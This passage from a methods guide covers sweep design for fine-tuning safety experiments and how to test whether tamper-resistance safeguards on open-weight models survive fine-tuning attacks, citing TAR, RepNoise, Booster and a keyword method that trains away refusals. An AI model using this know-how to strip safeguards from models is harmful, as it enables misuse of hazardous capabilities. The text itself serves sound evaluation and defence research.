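However, the tuned Llama model scored only 74.8% on a set of complex but harmless prompts, compared with 80.5% for the default baseline and 80.0% for weight averaging. Tuning also helped less against harder jailbreaks, where it reduced harmful replies from 57.5% to 48.9%, while weight averaging reduced them to 37.3%. The careful conclusion is that poor settings cause much of the measured damage, and that a new defence has to beat a well-tuned baseline.

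### What to tune for

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose settings by performance on the fine-tuning task and only then measure safety. People normally choose settings this way when they adapt a model for a job, so the safety result describes a model that someone might use. This procedure also gives different methods a common basis for comparison.

Their experiment covered four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five datasets, four of which had answers that a program could check. For each model and dataset, they trained with two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints per method to choose from. They didn't vary the learning rate, so their results probably understate how much the choice of settings matters.

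They picked the most accurate LoRA version, but chose SafeLoRA versions in two ways. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies:

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |
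| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |

The most accurate SafeLoRA version was less harmful than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable dataset, and the least harmful SafeLoRA version was less harmful in 15. The second comparison favors SafeLoRA because the LoRA versions weren't chosen for low harm. A slightly less accurate LoRA version might have been safer too.

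Choosing by the reported safety score also favours lucky results. If 20 versions were equally harmful and their noise were independent, the lowest score would on average be 1.87 standard deviations too low. Versions saved from the same run share some of their noise, so the real bias is smaller. Even without noise, this rule tends to favour weak training, because a model that has learned little has usually lost few refusals.

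Confirmation runs with fresh seeds remove only part of the bias if they use the same test prompts. They remove luck in training and in sampling replies, but the chosen setting may still suit those prompts unusually well. With 440 prompts and a 90% refusal rate, evaluation noise is about 1.4 points, so picking the best of 15 equally good settings could add up to 2.5 points to the score. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another fixes this. A project with 1,840 prompts could use 440 for selection and keep 1,400 for the final result.

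The experimenter should split each benchmark at random into one part for selection and one for reporting, rather than select on one benchmark and report on another. Otherwise, differences between the benchmarks would get mixed up with selection bias. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, for example, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after training on mathematics, was much safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

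Choosing by task score reduces the bias without a second set of prompts. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the task score and the noise in the safety score. If k settings are equally good, the expected bias in the safety score is

ρ × c(k) × τ

where τ is the noise in one safety score and c(k) is the bias factor from the previous section. With five settings and ρ = 0.2, the bias is 0.23τ, compared with 1.16τ when the safety score itself decides.

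Task score is still an incomplete guide. When several learning rates give nearly equal accuracy, noise may determine which safety result gets reported. A model can also score well on the task but respond badly to other prompts. The most accurate Qwen3-4B version trained on multiple-choice science questions scored 86.9% on the task, but the judge labelled 48.7% of its replies to safety prompts harmful. Models trained on this data often answered those prompts with a single letter, and the judge labelled many such answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether replies are coherent alongside safety.

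A workable compromise is to set a minimum task score and a coherence check, then use the selection prompts to choose the safest setting that passes both. The minimum should be the same for every condition. If it were 2 points below the highest score across all conditions, no SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B would qualify on the science task. Reporting that no version qualified is more informative than giving a low harmfulness score for a model that performs worse on the task.

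### Three meanings of an equal budget

"Both methods had the same tuning budget" can mean at least three things:

- **Equal runs:** every condition gets the same number of training runs.
- **Equal compute:** every condition gets the same number of full-run equivalents, so a method with slower training gets fewer runs.
- **Equal search space:** the experimenter searches every condition's settings over equally wide ranges at the same spacing, so a method with more settings gets more runs.

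These agree when conditions use the same compute per run and have the same hyperparameters, but they can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose a protective variant of LoRA doubles the training compute and adds a strength setting with three plausible values. In the running example, training accounts for 0.57 of a full run's compute and evaluation for 0.43, so one full-length run of the variant uses 2 × 0.57 + 0.43, or 1.57 full-run equivalents. With five learning rates, the variant has 15 combinations to try, compared with five for ordinary LoRA.

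Suppose also that the variant beats ordinary LoRA at only one of its 15 combinations. If the experimenter can't try them all and picks at random, a total budget of 29 full-run equivalents gives:

| Definition | LoRA runs | Variant runs | Total cost | Chance of finding the winning combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs | 11 | 11 | 28.3 | 73% |
| Equal compute | 14 | 9 | 28.1 | 60% |
| Equal search space | 5 | 15 | 28.6 | 100% |

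The variant always wins under equal search space but loses 40% of the time under equal compute. Both results are valid. Equal search space suits claims about how well each method can perform after thorough tuning, while equal compute suits claims about what a user with limited resources should choose. Giving each condition the same number of runs is easy to report and works well when the conditions need about the same compute per run.

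Ordinary LoRA gains little from its extra runs in this example. At the curvature used earlier, going from 5 learning rates to 14 lowers the worst regret from 1.4 points to 0.1, less than typical seed noise. Whether conditions get equal runs or equal compute, the experimenter could use some of those runs for extra seeds instead.

The choice of methods can also reduce the conflict. Among variants that change LoRA's structure, Lee and colleagues included only those with at most one extra structural hyperparameter and a similar number of trainable weights. A method that works over a wide range of settings also needs less searching. *AsFT* reduced harmful replies with little loss of accuracy at any strength between 0.1 and 10, so one or two values might be enough.

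To give methods equal search space, the experimenter should give each one a learning-rate range of the same width, centred on its own expected optimum. If ordinary LoRA does best at 1e-3, a variant that needs a rate 18 times lower does best at about 5.6e-5, close to the bottom of the running example's range. Whichever definition of equality the experimenter uses, the report should give the number of runs, the compute they used and the learning-rate ranges for every condition, so that readers can apply a different definition.

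### More runs for a shared baseline

Once you have chosen a setting for every condition, you don't have to split the confirmation runs equally among the conditions. Suppose a project compares k methods with one baseline and doesn't need to rank the methods. The baseline appears in all k comparisons, so extra baseline runs improve every comparison.

Let the baseline have n₀ runs and each method n. If all runs have seed noise σ, the difference between a method's average and the baseline's has variance

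σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n)

The total number of runs is N = n₀ + kn. An extra baseline run reduces the variance by about σ²/n₀². Spreading one extra run over the k methods gives each of them 1/k of a run and reduces the variance by about σ²/(kn²). At the best split these two gains are equal, so n₀² = kn² and

n₀ = √k × n

With 24 runs to divide among a baseline and four methods, the baseline should get 8 runs and each method 4. The variance of each comparison with the baseline is then σ²(1/8 + 1/4), or 0.375σ². An equal split would give each condition 4.8 runs on average and each comparison a variance of about 0.417σ². The unequal split therefore reduces the variance by 10% and the standard error by about 5%.

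This gain is modest, but it requires no extra runs and grows with the number of methods. With nine methods, the variance falls by 20%. The rule also reduces the correlation between comparisons, from 1/2 with an equal split to 1/3 with the 8-and-4 split. The comparisons are correlated because they share a baseline, so if the baseline happens to get bad seeds, all four methods look better than they are.

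This unequal split makes comparisons between the methods less precise. With four runs per method, the difference between two methods has variance 0.5σ², compared with 0.417σ² under an equal split. Researchers who want to identify the best of the four methods should therefore divide the runs equally.

If noise or cost differs between conditions, the same reasoning gives

n₀/n = (σ₀/σ₁) × √(k × C₁/C₀)

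where σ₀ and C₀ are the baseline's noise and cost per run, and σ₁ and C₁ are those of each method. If four methods each cost 1.57 times as much as the baseline, the baseline should get about 2.5 times as many runs as each method. An original model without any fine-tuning is a special case. It has no training seeds to repeat, so it needs only a careful evaluation.

The √k rule applies only to confirmation runs. Giving the baseline twice as many tuning runs would make the search unequal and could hide a real improvement.

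### When to drop a condition

When the budget is too small for every condition, dividing it among all of them can make every comparison unreliable. Suppose a project splits 24 full-length runs among a baseline and four methods. Each condition gets about five runs, enough for three learning rates and two confirmation runs. At the curvature used earlier, three rates over a range of two decades leave a worst-case regret of 5.7 points, compared with 1.4 for five rates. Differences of a few points between methods could then come entirely from where the grid points fall.

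With three conditions, a budget of 24 runs gives each condition five runs for the learning-rate search and three for confirmation. A project with good prior knowledge of each method's best rate could search just three rates, spaced by a factor of √10 around that value. With three confirmation runs, each condition would then need six runs, so the same budget would cover four conditions. However, no runs would be left for the edge rule if a prior turned out to be wrong.

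A reasonable test of a planned split is to work out the worst regret and standard error each condition would have. If either is larger than the difference the project hopes to detect, it should drop a condition. The project should decide this before seeing any safety results, because dropping a method after a poor pilot result is another form of selection.

The tuned baseline should be the last condition to cut, as Kim and colleagues' results show. The best condition to cut is usually a method that closely resembles another. Cutting models or datasets may be riskier than cutting methods, because SafeLoRA reduced harm in some of the model and dataset combinations that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested and increased it in others. Testing only Llama-3.1-8B on science questions would have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only Qwen3-4B on mathematics.

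Some conditions need little enough compute to keep, such as SafeLoRA, which adds only the compute for evaluation. A project can also run a method once at its published settings and label the result as untuned. That result can suggest an effect is worth investigating, but it shouldn't appear in a ranking alongside tuned methods.

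## Sweeps behind claims that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning

A claim that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning covers every setting in some range, so one setting that removes the safeguard refutes the claim, even if the safeguard survives a hundred others. In a sweep that compares two training methods, by contrast, one unusual run has little effect on the averages. If nobody finds a setting that removes the safeguard, the safeguard may be strong or the search may have been weak. A small search therefore tends to make the safeguard look stronger than it is, which gives its developers little reason to search hard.

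These claims matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

### Breadth before repeats

Suppose a project has k runs and could spend them on k random settings with one seed each, or on k/s settings with s seeds each. Let q be the chance that a run at a given setting removes the safeguard. With one seed per setting, the chance that every run misses is

(average of (1 − q))^k

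With s seeds per setting it is

(average of (1 − q)^s)^(k/s)

For a fixed number of runs, testing each setting with s seeds is at least as likely to miss a setting that removes the safeguard as drawing a new random setting for every run. This is because the average of the s-th powers of a set of probabilities is at least as large as the s-th power of their average. The two approaches are equally likely to miss only if every setting has the same chance of removing the safeguard. If 10% of settings always remove it and the rest never do, 40 runs have a 1.5% chance of missing when each uses a new setting, and a 43% chance when they cover 8 settings with five seeds each.

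The search should also cover random seeds, because if a safeguard fails with one seed and holds with four others, an attacker can keep the model in which it failed. A lucky seed can bias a comparison between methods, but here it is a real success for the attacker. An apparent failure can also come from noise in the evaluation. If 40 trained models all have a true refusal rate of 83% on harmful requests, and each is tested on its own sample of 440 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 79% on average. An apparent failure near the threshold therefore needs a second evaluation on fresh prompts.

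### What a failed search shows

Suppose an evaluator draws k settings independently at random, with a fresh seed for each run, and none removes the safeguard. By the earlier hit formula, if a share p of the search space would remove it, all k trials miss with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p < 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If the true share were above this limit, the search would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a failure. When the outcome also depends on the seed, p is the average chance of failure over the search space.

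| Random trials, none successful | Upper limit on the share that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Beyond about 20 trials, the limit is close to 3/k. It applies only to the range the evaluator searched. An evaluator could make a safeguard look stronger by adding learning rates too low to change the model, since these lower the share of fine-tuning runs that defeat it.

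The formula assumes random trials, so it does not apply to a grid. If the damaging rates form a single unbroken band and none of the running example's five rates produces a failure, the band covers less than a quarter of the range. This is a tighter limit than the 45% from five random trials. Without the single-band assumption, the grid gives no useful limit, because damaging rates could fill most of every gap.

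The formula becomes usable if the evaluator divides the range into k equal cells and draws one random setting from each. If pᵢ is the share of settings in cell i that would succeed, the probability that no run succeeds is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so this product is at most (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the pᵢ, and the limit still holds. With five learning-rate cells at each of three step counts, the limit is 18% if none of the 15 runs succeeds.

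The formula doesn't apply to adaptive methods such as TPE either, because misleading early scores can steer them away from a region where the safeguard fails. Adaptive methods often find failures in fewer runs, which makes them stronger attacks, but only the random trials they run before they start adapting count towards the limit. If these are the first 10 of 40, the limit is 26%, not 7.2%. An evaluator could sensibly run a random search first to calculate the limit, then an adaptive search around the most damaging results.

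Even a small share of settings that remove a safeguard may matter to someone who searches for them deliberately. If the share is 2%, 40 random trials have a 45% chance of missing them all. A persistent searcher would need 50 trials on average to find one, which would cost about $310 at the running example's prices. Such a person also has no reason to search at random, so the share is a poor guide to how hard these settings are to find on purpose. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which changing a single training option raised the attack success rate from 4.0% to 44.9%. A search that held this option at its first value would have made the defence look nearly unbreakable.

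### How the claim for TAR changed

The defence TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) shows how much a claim of robustness can depend on the sweep behind it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model so that its safeguard survived them. Their main tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%.

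An undefended Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% after attacks with 26 fine-tuning configurations. Four other defences averaged between 61% and 66% after the same attacks.

The 26 configurations varied the dataset, optimiser, batch size and schedule, but all ran for 500 steps and they used only three learning rates: 2e-6, 2e-5 and 4e-5. For these tests, TAR's training had simulated only the two higher rates. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable at some learning rates outside its training.

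TAR's developers also added attacks to the list when they found ones that broke earlier versions. Including one such type in the simulated attacks lowered the score after that type of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is a good way to develop a defence, but an attack used to develop it is no longer an independent test, so the final test needs configurations that the developers have not used.

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps across 28 configurations. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested that claim using only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack it covered. They reran three of the original 1,000-step configurations with the original code and five seeds each. The TAR paper had reported no recovery of the suppressed knowledge in two of them and a score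 of about 45% in the third. In the reruns, the highest score for each configuration exceeded 60%. The published scores were within the range of the reruns, so they were real results that happened to favour the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software library that had replaced their chosen seeds with a default, so the test runs repeated data orders from the simulated attacks. With this fault corrected, TAR still resisted fine-tuning for 500 steps in nearly all configurations, but at 1,000 steps the result varied with the seed. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

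Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, another defence. Its developers had tested three learning rates between 3e-5 and 8e-5, with the data in a fixed order, and had warned that higher rates could break it. At two of the three rates, the most harmful model from five reruns was almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack.

Averaging had also made TAR look stronger. Of the 28 original configurations, 20 were variations of fine-tuning on one dataset, and only two used the type of fine-tuning that worked best against TAR. If 26 configurations left the score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, barely above guessing. That average would obscure the two failures, which are what matter for a security claim.

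Qi and colleagues found their most reliable configuration by studying how TAR affected training and designing a test around what they saw, rather than by sampling. A random search of any feasible size could have missed it.

An evaluation can also miss a broken safeguard. An early TAR model scored near 25% in the standard question format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues changed the format and answer extraction method. If an evaluation detects only 80% of failures, 40 random trials with no detected failure give a 95% upper bound of 9.0%, instead of 7.2%, on the share of fine-tuning settings that break the safeguard.

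### Searching 40 settings for each attack

Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely in *TamperBench*. Their learning rates ranged from 1e-6 to 1e-3, a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of 20 in the TAR tests, and their runs lasted from 16 to 1,024 steps. They call the 40 trials for each attack independent, but they used an adaptive search, so the 7.2% limit would not have applied even if all the trials had failed. This doesn't weaken their main finding, because at least one attack succeeded against every model.

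The five defended models in the main test were all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The undefended model's worst harmfulness score was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CRL defence lowered it to 0.87, and the TAR defence lowered it to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the capability test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The 10% limit on lost capability applies to each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model could stay within the limit while being far less useful than an ordinary model.

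Some limit of this kind is necessary. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B answered 18% of the capability questions correctly, down from 59%. A model in that state may comply with harmful requests without being able to help much. But the test used only 560 questions, so chance could decide whether a borderline trial counts. At a score of 45%, one measurement has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the limit is only 4.5 points below the starting score. The winning model should therefore be given a longer capability test.

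The result held for larger models. After 30 trials of one attack, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93, each scoring higher than the 8-billion-parameter model in its family.

Developers of a failed defence might object that the evaluator used poor settings for it. Hossain and colleagues tested this objection with two defences, Booster and a second implementation of TAR, on three models. They created a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and a small proportion of harmful data. On each undefended model, they ran a 40-trial search for the attack's most damaging settings. They then used 30 trials to tune each defence against those settings, and searched again for the best attacks on the tuned models. The second search matters because a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fail against a slightly different one.

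Tuning the defences lowered harmfulness scores under the weaker attack. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. TAR's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuned defences also reduced capability less than untuned ones in five of six cases. Under the full attack, every combination of defence and model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning. The claim that Booster protects Qwen3-8B is therefore well supported only for the weaker attack, and it is false for the full attack.

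### Long runs and broad searches

The number of steps in these tests varies widely. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while in tests by outside groups the best defences withstood several hundred.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related text. The researchers compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers and found that it used the most steps, the most unique examples and the largest product of steps and batch size.

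| Study | Learning rates | Longest run (steps) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised biosecurity tests | 2e-6, 2e-5, 4e-5 | 500 | 26 configurations, 3 seeds each |
| Qi and colleagues, TAR reruns | 2e-5 | 1,000 | 3 configurations, 5 seeds each |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2e-5 | 10,000 | 4 per model |
| Hossain and colleagues | 1e-6 to 1e-3 | 1,024 | 40 trials per fine-tuning attack and model |

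Comparing fine-tuning runs by step count alone exaggerates some differences and hides others. O'Brien and colleagues ran 20 times as many steps as the revised TAR tests, but their batches held 16 examples and most TAR batches held 64, so they processed only five times as many examples. Their examples were up to 2,048 tokens long, compared with 256 in some TAR datasets, so they could have processed about 37 times as many tokens. Claims about resistance should therefore include the batch size and number of tokens as well as the number of steps.

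The *Deep Ignorance* test used long runs, but only four of them, all at one learning rate. Even if those runs had used randomly drawn settings, four failed attacks would only limit the share of successful settings to 53%. Higher rates could also move the weights further in fewer steps. By the earlier rule of learning rate times steps, 10,000 steps at 2e-5 can move a weight by about 0.2, and 1,024 steps at 1e-3 by about 1.0. There is still some reason to expect the result to hold at other rates, because a model that never learned the material has to be taught it, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. However, no defence in the study resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with another method.

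### Whether unlimited search is a fair standard

Safeguard developers can reply that no defence for open weights could survive an unlimited search. With enough compute, an attacker could train a new model that never had the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume a limited attacker, who might fine-tune for 500 steps but would not use a significant fraction of the compute that pre-training took. A defence that increases the compute needed for misuse may be worthwhile even if it eventually fails.

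This is a good argument for stating a limit, but it doesn't excuse claims that fail within their own limits. Qi and colleagues needed only five seeds to overturn the original TAR results. The limit also shouldn't depend on how much testing the developer's budget allows, because one successful attacker can publish the resulting weights, and then nobody else has to search. It should match the budget of the most capable attacker the safeguard is supposed to stop, which also determines the range of settings to search.

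Giving the attacker unlimited search in the threat model doesn't strengthen a claim of robustness if the evaluation leaves that search out. *INSEP* (2026) presents a defence against tampering that edits the weights without fine-tuning. Its threat model gives the attacker unbounded compute for choosing settings, but its main comparison uses default settings for every attack and defence. The main results therefore show how the defences perform against default attacks, but don't test the attacker that the paper describes. A separate search tried 100 settings for each of five defences.

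An ordinary user, such as a company fine-tuning a model on its own documents, isn't trying to remove the safeguard, so the share of settings that remove it is close to what the developer needs to know. If the evaluator samples settings and data in the proportions customers use, 40 runs without a failure support the claim that fewer than 7.2% of such jobs would break the safeguard, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker.

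### Stating a search budget

Qi and colleagues point to the ratings that testing laboratories give safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Someone may still be able to open the safe, but another laboratory can repeat the test, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

A claim about a safeguard can take the same form. For the running example, it could read:

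*In 40 runs, no model that kept at least 90% of its original capability score refused fewer than 80% of harmful requests. Each run used a fresh seed, a learning rate drawn at random on a log scale from 3e-5 to 3e-3, and 100, 300 or 1,000 steps with equal probability.*

The full statement would also name the model, training data, batch size, LoRA settings and evaluation prompts. On average, a run uses about 0.7 times the compute of a full run, so the search uses about as much as 28 full runs. If the safeguard holds in every run, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of settings in this range break it. A single model trained within the range that fails on fresh prompts would refute the stronger claim that no setting in the range breaks the safeguard. A failure at 3,000 steps would not contradict the claim, because that step count is outside the range.

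Evaluators can also measure how much training it takes to defeat a safeguard. *DETER* (2026) does this for models trained to lack medical knowledge. For each model and fine-tuning seed, it selects the learning rate that reaches a target level of performance in the fewest steps. It then divides the number of tokens needed by the number needed for a model trained on filtered data. A ratio of 3 means the attacker needs three times as much fine-tuning data as for the filtered model. This measure captures partial protection, where a defence slows an attacker without stopping them, and choosing the fastest rate prevents a badly tuned attack from inflating the ratio. The ratio still depends on which rates the evaluator tries. *DETER* also pretrains each model only once, so its ratios are better evidence about those particular models than about the method used to train them.

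Whichever form the claim takes, the evaluator should run the same search on an unprotected copy of the model. If the search can't remove the refusals from that copy, its failure on the protected model is not evidence that the safeguard works.

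## Complete designs for 12, 48 and 200 runs

In the running example, five learning rates, three run lengths, three seeds and two conditions would take 63 full-run equivalents, not counting confirmation runs. A smaller evaluation leaves budget for confirmation runs. Each selection run can generate one reply to each of 440 prompts, and each confirmation run one reply to each of the other 1,400. A 1,000-step confirmation run then costs 3.92 dollars, which the designs below use as one full-run equivalent.

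With this evaluation, testing five learning rates at each of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps takes at most 7 full-run equivalents per condition and seed. Paying for a judge doesn't raise that maximum, because a selection run has less than a third as many replies to judge as a confirmation run.

All three designs use the selection rule suggested earlier, which is to choose the safest 1,000-step setting that meets a minimum task score and passes a coherence check.

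In the designs below, the smallest detectable effect is the difference in refusal rate that a t-test at the 5% level would detect in 80% of repeated experiments. With seed noise of 2 points and a refusal rate near 90%, one confirmation run has total noise of about 2.2 points.

### Twelve full-run equivalents

| Stage | Runs per condition | Conditions | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: 1e-4, 3e-4 and 1e-3, one seed | 3 | 2 | 6 |
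| Confirmation: chosen rate, fresh seeds | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | | | 12 |

Every run lasts 1,000 steps, and the whole design costs about 45 dollars. The three rates include both published recommendations for Llama-3.1-8B and leave out 3e-3, where training often fails. If the protective variant is known to need a different rate, its three rates should be the same multiples of its own default.

The smallest difference this design can detect is about 6.6 points, so it can support a claim that a large effect can occur or that one method beats another by a wide margin. It provides almost no evidence about the shape of a curve or what a determined attacker could achieve.

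Skipping the search and running six seeds per condition at one published learning rate would lower the detectable difference to 3.9 points. But any difference found might come from the learning rate rather than the condition, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison of PiSSA with ordinary LoRA. Cutting the confirmation runs to one per condition would be worse. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites simulations in which single-run comparisons reported a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

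One method's best rate may still fall between the three points. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), ordinary LoRA's average accuracy on Llama-2-7B peaked at 77.6% near 2e-4 and fell to 66.2% at 5e-5 and 61.1% at 5e-4. Fitting a separate parabola to each side of that peak suggests that accuracy would be about 3 points lower at both 1e-4 and 3e-4. If a rival method's best rate were on the grid, its true lead of 5 points over LoRA could look like 8. The paper's own variant led ordinary LoRA by 3.3 points at LoRA's best rate and by 13.7 points at the lowest rate tested.

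### Forty-eight full-run equivalents

| Stage | Runs per condition | Conditions | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: five rates × 100, 300 and 1,000 steps × two seeds | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Confirmation: chosen rate at 1,000 steps, fresh seeds | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | | | 48 |

The rates are 3e-5, 1e-4, 3e-4, 1e-3 and 3e-3. The 80 runs cost about $185, and the smallest detectable difference between the two methods falls to 2.9 points. Of the three budgets, this is the smallest at which it is reasonably safe to claim that one method beats another.

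It also supports a rough claim about training strength. If the effect of run length is the same at every learning rate, the difference between two run lengths, averaged over five rates and two seeds, has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so changes of a little over 3 points are detectable.

The selection runs can also show whether a protective method does more than slow learning down. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. They converted each share of unsafe answers, p, to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area below it. The converted shares followed

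Φ⁻¹(share in the other field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(share in the trained field)

with nearly the same α and β across most models. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training time mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the last three layers made the line shallower, so less of the behaviour spread for the same amount learned.

An experimenter could plot task score against refusals in the same way. If the protective variant's points fall on ordinary LoRA's line, a lower learning rate would probably have protected refusals just as well. But the data in that study taught the unsafe behaviour directly, and no one has shown that refusals lost through training on harmless data follow such a line.

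The main weakness of the 48-run design is the spacing of its step counts and learning rates. It could miss a peak in harm between 300 and 1,000 steps, and the placement of the learning rates can create a difference of up to 1.4 points at the curvature used earlier. A measured difference of 3 points is therefore less reliable than you would conclude from its p-value alone.

### Two hundred full-run equivalents

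| Stage | Runs per condition | Conditions | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: same grid and seeds as the 48-run design | 30 | 5 | 70 |
| Refinement: two new rates at 1,000 steps × two seeds | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Confirmation: protective methods | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Confirmation: ordinary LoRA | 36 | 1 | 36 |
| Reserve for failed runs | | | 2 |
| Total | | | 200 |

The two refined rates lie halfway between the best rate and its neighbours on a log scale. They reduce the worst effect of grid placement from 1.4 points to about 0.4. Ordinary LoRA gets twice as many confirmation runs as each other method because it appears in all four comparisons.

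After correcting for four comparisons, the smallest detectable difference is 2.1 points. This is only modestly better than 2.9 because most of the extra runs go to three more methods. Using all 200 runs on two conditions with the original grid would lower it to about 0.9 points, but grid placement could then produce a larger difference than the one being measured.

The design assumes that every method takes the same compute to train as ordinary LoRA. If one takes twice as much, the project should drop a method.

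| Budget | Claims supported | Detectable difference at seed noise of 1, 2 or 3 points | Main objection left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A large effect can occur; one method is far better | 3.9, 6.6, 9.5 | The best rate may fall between three points |
| 48 | One method beats another; rough curve over training strength | 1.7, 2.9, 4.1 | Wide gaps between rates and between run lengths |
| 200 | Several tuned methods beat a baseline; rough curve for each | 1.3, 2.1, 3.0 | One model and one dataset |

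Running more seeds doesn't show whether a result holds for other models and datasets. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the effect of SafeLoRA changed direction between combinations of model and dataset. Even in Mukherjee and colleagues' work, where one line fit most models, one model's slope for one pair of fields was 0.16, while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. If generality matters more than the number of methods, a project could run the 48-run design on four combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 192 runs.

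### The 48-run design for a safeguard

None of the three designs is suitable for a claim that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning. The 48-run comparison covers only 15 sweep points and spends 20 full runs repeating settings chosen for their safety, while an attacker would look for the most harmful one. The same budget goes further like this:

| Stage | Runs | Full-run equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Random search on the protected model, fresh seed each time | 40 | 20.9 |
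| The first ten of those settings on an unprotected copy | 10 | 5.2 |
| 1,000-step runs near the most damaging results | 11 | 11.0 |
| 3,000-step runs at the most damaging rates | 3 | 8.4 |
| Retests of apparent failures on fresh prompts | | 2.5 |
| Total | | 48.0 |

The random search draws its settings as described in the sample claim in the previous section, and every run gets the 1,400-prompt evaluation.

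The 40 random trials can reliably find settings where the attack succeeds only if those settings make up at least 7.2% of the search space. That share, rather than a difference in refusal rates, is the smallest effect this design can reliably detect. The 11 follow-up runs strengthen the attack but don't lower that limit, and the ten runs on the unprotected copy check that the attack works at all.

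The three long runs test whether the safeguard only delays the damage. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a defence that constrains selected internal features of a model to stop it becoming broadly misaligned. The defence worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further training. For the longer runs, the researchers replaced a decaying learning rate with a constant rate half as high, which kept the total update in the first pass roughly the same. The extra passes, rather than a larger update in the first pass, therefore probably caused the misalignment to return.

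A safeguard that holds for 1,000 steps and fails at 3,000 can still be useful, but its developers should report both results. The design can't rule out an attack tailored to a weakness in that safeguard, like the one Qi and colleagues devised against TAR.

### The 48-run design for showing that an effect can occur

Showing that an effect can occur may take very few runs if the effect is large. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmless data can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. They added safety-related keywords to harmless instructions, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tended to refuse them, and then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. They ran one seed for each combination of three keyword positions and three keyword counts, with 300 steps per run. Using the running example's compute figures, those nine runs would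 take about 3.4 full-run equivalents.

| Keyword position | Harmful prompts answered, 1 keyword | 2 keywords | 4 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the instruction | 13% | 9% | 17% |
| End of the instruction | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Scattered | 11% | 32% | 69% |

With four keywords, the untrained model refused 91% of the instructions when the keywords were scattered and 94% when they were at the end. After training, the results for the two placements differed by 64 points. That gap is more than ten times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs, even at the highest seed noise Fraser and colleagues measured, so repeating the cells would add little evidence that the effect exists. This reasoning does not apply to the small differences in the first two rows, and Wang and colleagues say they rely only on the large contrasts.

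The grid has two weaknesses that extra seeds wouldn't fix. Its score counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is incoherent. It also tests only one run length, and results can depend on run length. On a smaller Llama model, keywords at the end of the instruction produced an early rise in harmful compliance that had largely disappeared by step 300.

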